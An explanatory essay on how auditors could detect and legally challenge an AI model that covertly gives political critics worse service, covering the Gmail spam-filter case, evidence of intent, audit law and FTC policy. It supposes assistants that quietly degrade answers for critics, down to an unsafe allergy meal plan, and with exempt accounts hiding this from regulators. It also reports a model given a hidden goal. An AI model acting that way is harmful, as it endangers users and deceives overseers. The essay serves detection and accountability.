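A dispute over Gmail's spam filter shows how a large political gap can have an innocent explanation. In 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail sent nearly all of its emails to spam at the end of each month, when its emails usually raised the most money. The complaint cited a North Carolina State University study in which Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones.

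The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), though the judge called the case "relatively close". Outlook and Yahoo had smaller biases in the opposite direction from Gmail's, and the study reported no reason to think that any of the companies had acted deliberately. Gmail's filter also reacted faster than the other two to what users did with their emails, and the judge thought this a more plausible cause than bad faith. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, suggests that Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam.

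The RNC had also run a paired test, sending two groups of users the same email from the same sender and changing only the link to its donation page. One version arrived normally and the other went almost entirely to spam. The RNC conceded that this suggested Gmail was not filtering by the emails' content. The judge had to decide only whether the allegations made bad faith plausible, so the case never established what caused the gap.

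An auditor of an AI assistant can test the rival explanations more directly.

| Rival explanation | What would favour it over a deliberate rule |
|---|---|
| Accommodation | The answers differ only where the user's views suggest a preference, and both sides get what they would like |
| A safety filter that reacts to topics | Supporters who mention the same topic approvingly get equally poor service |
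| Associations learned in training | The gap exists before the company's own fine-tuning, or in models from unrelated companies |
| Dialect or language | The gap remains when the auditor removes the politics but keeps the dialect |
| Chance | The gap disappears in a larger test on new tasks |
| An outage or a busy server | Both users wait equally long when they send their requests at the same moment |

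Accommodation is easy to rule out in the dinner example, because no parent of a child with a nut allergy wants nuts in the plan. Topic filters are harder to judge. A filter that reacts equally to praise and criticism of the government isn't targeting critics by their opinions, but someone may have chosen its topics because critics raise them more often. The auditor would need to see the list of topics and find out who wrote it.

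Learned associations are the hardest to distinguish from a deliberate rule, because both can be in the model's weights and both can respond to many related signals. Companies usually train a model on general text first and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. If only the fine-tuned version shows the gap, something in the fine-tuning caused it, but the gap could still be an unintended side effect, as CrowdStrike suspected with DeepSeek. More paired tests won't show whether the gap was deliberate, so the auditor needs evidence of what people at the company did.

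### What would count as evidence of intent

The clearest evidence is a written rule, such as an instruction in the system prompt to make less effort for critics, which is hard to explain innocently. For a configuration entry such as "segment 7", the auditor has to find out how the company defines the segment, who created it and what reason they gave at the time. Change records may show all of this, and the auditor can compare their dates with the date when the gap appeared.

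Training data can show what somebody wanted a model to learn. Examples in which the assistant does careful work for supporters and careless work for critics would be strong evidence of intent, though an outsider might have planted them. Access to such data can determine whether an investigation succeeds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal. The auditors with the weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only question the model did not.

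Internal messages can show what people at a company knew. If the company's own tests showed that critics got worse service and a manager decided not to fix the problem, the company is choosing to keep the gap, even if it began by accident.

A hidden way to restore normal service also shows that whoever built it knew about the restriction. The Polish hackers found that a sequence of button presses in the driver's cab could unlock some of the trains. Woźniak also says that the cab display, which ran on a separate system from the locked controllers, apparently showed a copyright warning if a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. The lock used the same period, and two separate systems are unlikely to share such an unusual condition by coincidence. In an AI product, the equivalent of the button sequence might be a list of accounts, such as those of journalists and regulators,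 that are exempt from the slower service.

Outsiders rarely get this evidence without legal powers or a leak like the one that exposed Uber's Greyball. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff can usually demand internal documents only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. The RNC's case failed at that stage because its allegations of political hostility were too speculative, so it never got the documents that might have confirmed or refuted them. A regulator, however, can demand records before going to court.

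### What an auditor may legally do

In the US, researchers long worried that using false accounts might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and many websites' terms forbid invented identities. Christian Sandvig, who helped define the five audit designs, challenged the law with other researchers in 2016. They wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that violating a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

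These rulings don't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads through a browser extension installed by volunteers. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT used a similar design. Automated collection carries a similar risk. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that scraping public web pages probably doesn't violate the hacking law, but hiQ, the company doing the scraping, later lost to LinkedIn on contract grounds. An assistant's answers are usually behind a login, so the 2022 ruling offers an auditor less protection.

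Legal protection for security research covers only part of an audit. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it defines that as research into security flaws. Testing whether a product writes less secure code for some users might qualify, but testing whether it responds more slowly when they ask for dinner plans probably wouldn't. Copyright law also forbids breaking digital locks on software, with an exemption for security research on lawfully acquired devices. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research into AI bias, largely because the main obstacles were terms of service and closed accounts rather than digital locks.

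*Top System* (2021) is the most useful ruling for someone examining a device in the EU. The EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops it from working properly. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and must follow any relevant conditions in the contract. Newag argues in its copyright suit that the hackers unlocked trains by changing stored values, so they corrected no error and didn't need to decompile anything. Woźniak replies that nobody can know which value to change without first understanding the program. An auditor who wants to study a speaker's code without repairing it has a weaker legal case, though EU law separately lets a lawful user observe and test a program while running it.

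The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights, and can also get access to public data. Chatbots don't clearly fit either category. A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, can be covered by that platform's duties. ChatGPT is a separate service, but OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for its search feature in 2025, and the European Commission began to assess whether to designate it. Even if ChatGPT were designated as a search engine, the Act might not cover its work on code or meal plans, and a smart speaker is even less likely to be covered.

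EU data protection law may be more useful. It lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which can include what the company has inferred. Volunteers in an audit could request their own records and check whether the company has put critics and supporters in different segments. The company might withhold some details as trade secrets.

### Whether the worse service is itself unlawful

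In much of the US, a business may legally treat customers differently because of their politics. The federal law on public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants, bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion or national origin, but not politics. Washington, DC, and Seattle are among the places that also protect political affiliation or ideology. California's broad Unruh Civil Rights Act doesn't list politics, and the judge in the Gmail case held that it doesn't cover political affiliation, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*.

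The Ninth Circuit avoided that question in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), ruling that the RNC couldn't sue under the Unruh Act because it was neither a Gmail user nor a prospective one. A person who got a dangerous dinner plan from their own assistant wouldn't have that problem, though they would still have to persuade a court that the law covers politics. The ruling sets no precedent. The RNC also could not get an injunction under California's unfair competition law, partly because it said the problem had stopped in October 2022. A company that quietly repairs its product after an auditor complains might also escape an injunction.

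The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination based on political opinion, but it binds mainly public authorities, so protection against private companies depends largely on national law. French criminal law forbids refusing someone goods or services because of their political opinions, though a slow or careless answer may not count as a refusal. Dutch equal treatment law covers political conviction when businesses offer goods and services. Data protection law also generally forbids companies from processing data about people's political opinions without explicit consent or another specific justification. Inferring a customer's politics in order to serve them badly could therefore be illegal even where discrimination law doesn't apply.

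### The Federal Trade Commission's approach

Consumer law can apply to companies that discrimination law doesn't cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has applied that ban to political treatment of users several times since 2025. In February 2025, the FTC (2025) asked the public how technology platforms "deny or degrade" access to services because of users' speech or affiliations, including what users do outside the platform. It gave "shadow banning", or secretly reducing a user's reach, as one example. The free speech group FIRE objected that the agency was relabelling editorial decisions it disliked as unfair trade practices.

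In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned Google's parent company that partisan spam filtering might break the law. Google replied that its filters use objective signals that apply equally to every sender, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). That could be true even if the filters blocked far more emails from one party, because users may mark that party's emails as spam more often.

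A March 2026 letter from the FTC to the payment company Visa comes closest to the dinner example (FTC, 2026). Under the FTC's legal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Ferguson argued that denying people financial services over their politics meets this test, particularly when their political activity had "no logical connection to, or material bearing on," the business relationship. This reasoning would apply well to covert degradation, since users can't avoid something they don't know about. Substantial injury would be easier to prove for an allergic reaction than for a seven-second delay. However, the letter is a warning about payments, and no court has tested this argument against an AI assistant.

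The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes a different approach, treating undisclosed ideological steering in chatbots as possible deception. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it, and the public could comment until July 31 (FTC, 2026). The official record still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

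Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the draft's legal argument concerns claims about a chatbot, not what the chatbot tells people. A company may give its model any ideology if it doesn't suggest otherwise. But the draft also argues that companies imply neutrality when they market AI as an accurate tool for solving problems, so they would need a prominent disclosure to correct that impression. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, thinks this comes close to a theory the agency rejected in *International Harvester*, where it refused to treat pure silence about a product's danger as deception and relied on unfairness instead.

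Under the draft, a company that advertises equal effort for everyone while instructing its model to neglect critics would clearly face legal trouble. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that wrong answers caused by genuine technical limits would not violate the law on their own, but that overstating a system's reliability still could. By the same reasoning, an accidental gap in service might not be a violation by itself, but a company that knew about it and kept advertising equal service could be deceiving its customers.

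### Speech or service

AI companies can argue that the US Constitution protects their control over what their models write. The ACLU (2026) compares a developer's rules for a chatbot with the editorial choices of newspapers and social media platforms, which the Supreme Court treated as protected speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). EFF (2026) objects that the FTC's proposed policy statement would have the agency judge which outputs are accurate enough. Requiring disclosures might not solve the constitutional problem, because courts have repeatedly rejected laws that made platforms explain their views on controversial subjects. Sayyed (2026) is more sympathetic to the proposal, arguing that consumers deserve to know if a system they rely on has objectives they wouldn't reasonably expect.

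The free speech argument is strongest when users ask for political content, because a company that won't write campaign speeches for one party is choosing which messages to produce. But a request for a sorting program or a week of nut-free dinners is closer to a request for a repair, and the company has no message to protect by doing the work badly. The ACLU makes a similar distinction, arguing that the law can regulate AI used for conduct, such as screening job applicants, and that commercial discrimination isn't speech. However, its examples concern areas such as jobs, housing and credit, where the law already forbids certain kinds of discrimination. Classifying a dinner plan as a service doesn't by itself make it illegal to discriminate by political opinion.

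Another difficulty is that some services consist of writing. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to create wedding websites whose message she opposed. An AI company could argue that writing code or advice is expressive too. But the designer objected to a message and said she would serve gay customers who wanted other work. When a product gives supporters a safe dinner plan and critics a dangerous one, the quality of the service depends on the customer. *Moody* also concerned platforms' content standards, which the Court described as "user-agnostic", whereas a rule that singles out critics depends on who the user is. These differences favour the critic, though no US court appears to have ruled on such a case.

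Even people who want this treatment to be illegal may not trust the government to police it. The ACLU warns that officials with power over editorial choices will use that power to promote their own views. A government may also have little reason to expose a product that gives its own critics worse service. The Foundation for American Innovation raises this conflict of interest for AI used in government, because the executive branch evaluates the models and has great influence over the companies that make them. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, possibly within the Government Accountability Office, and suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models now.
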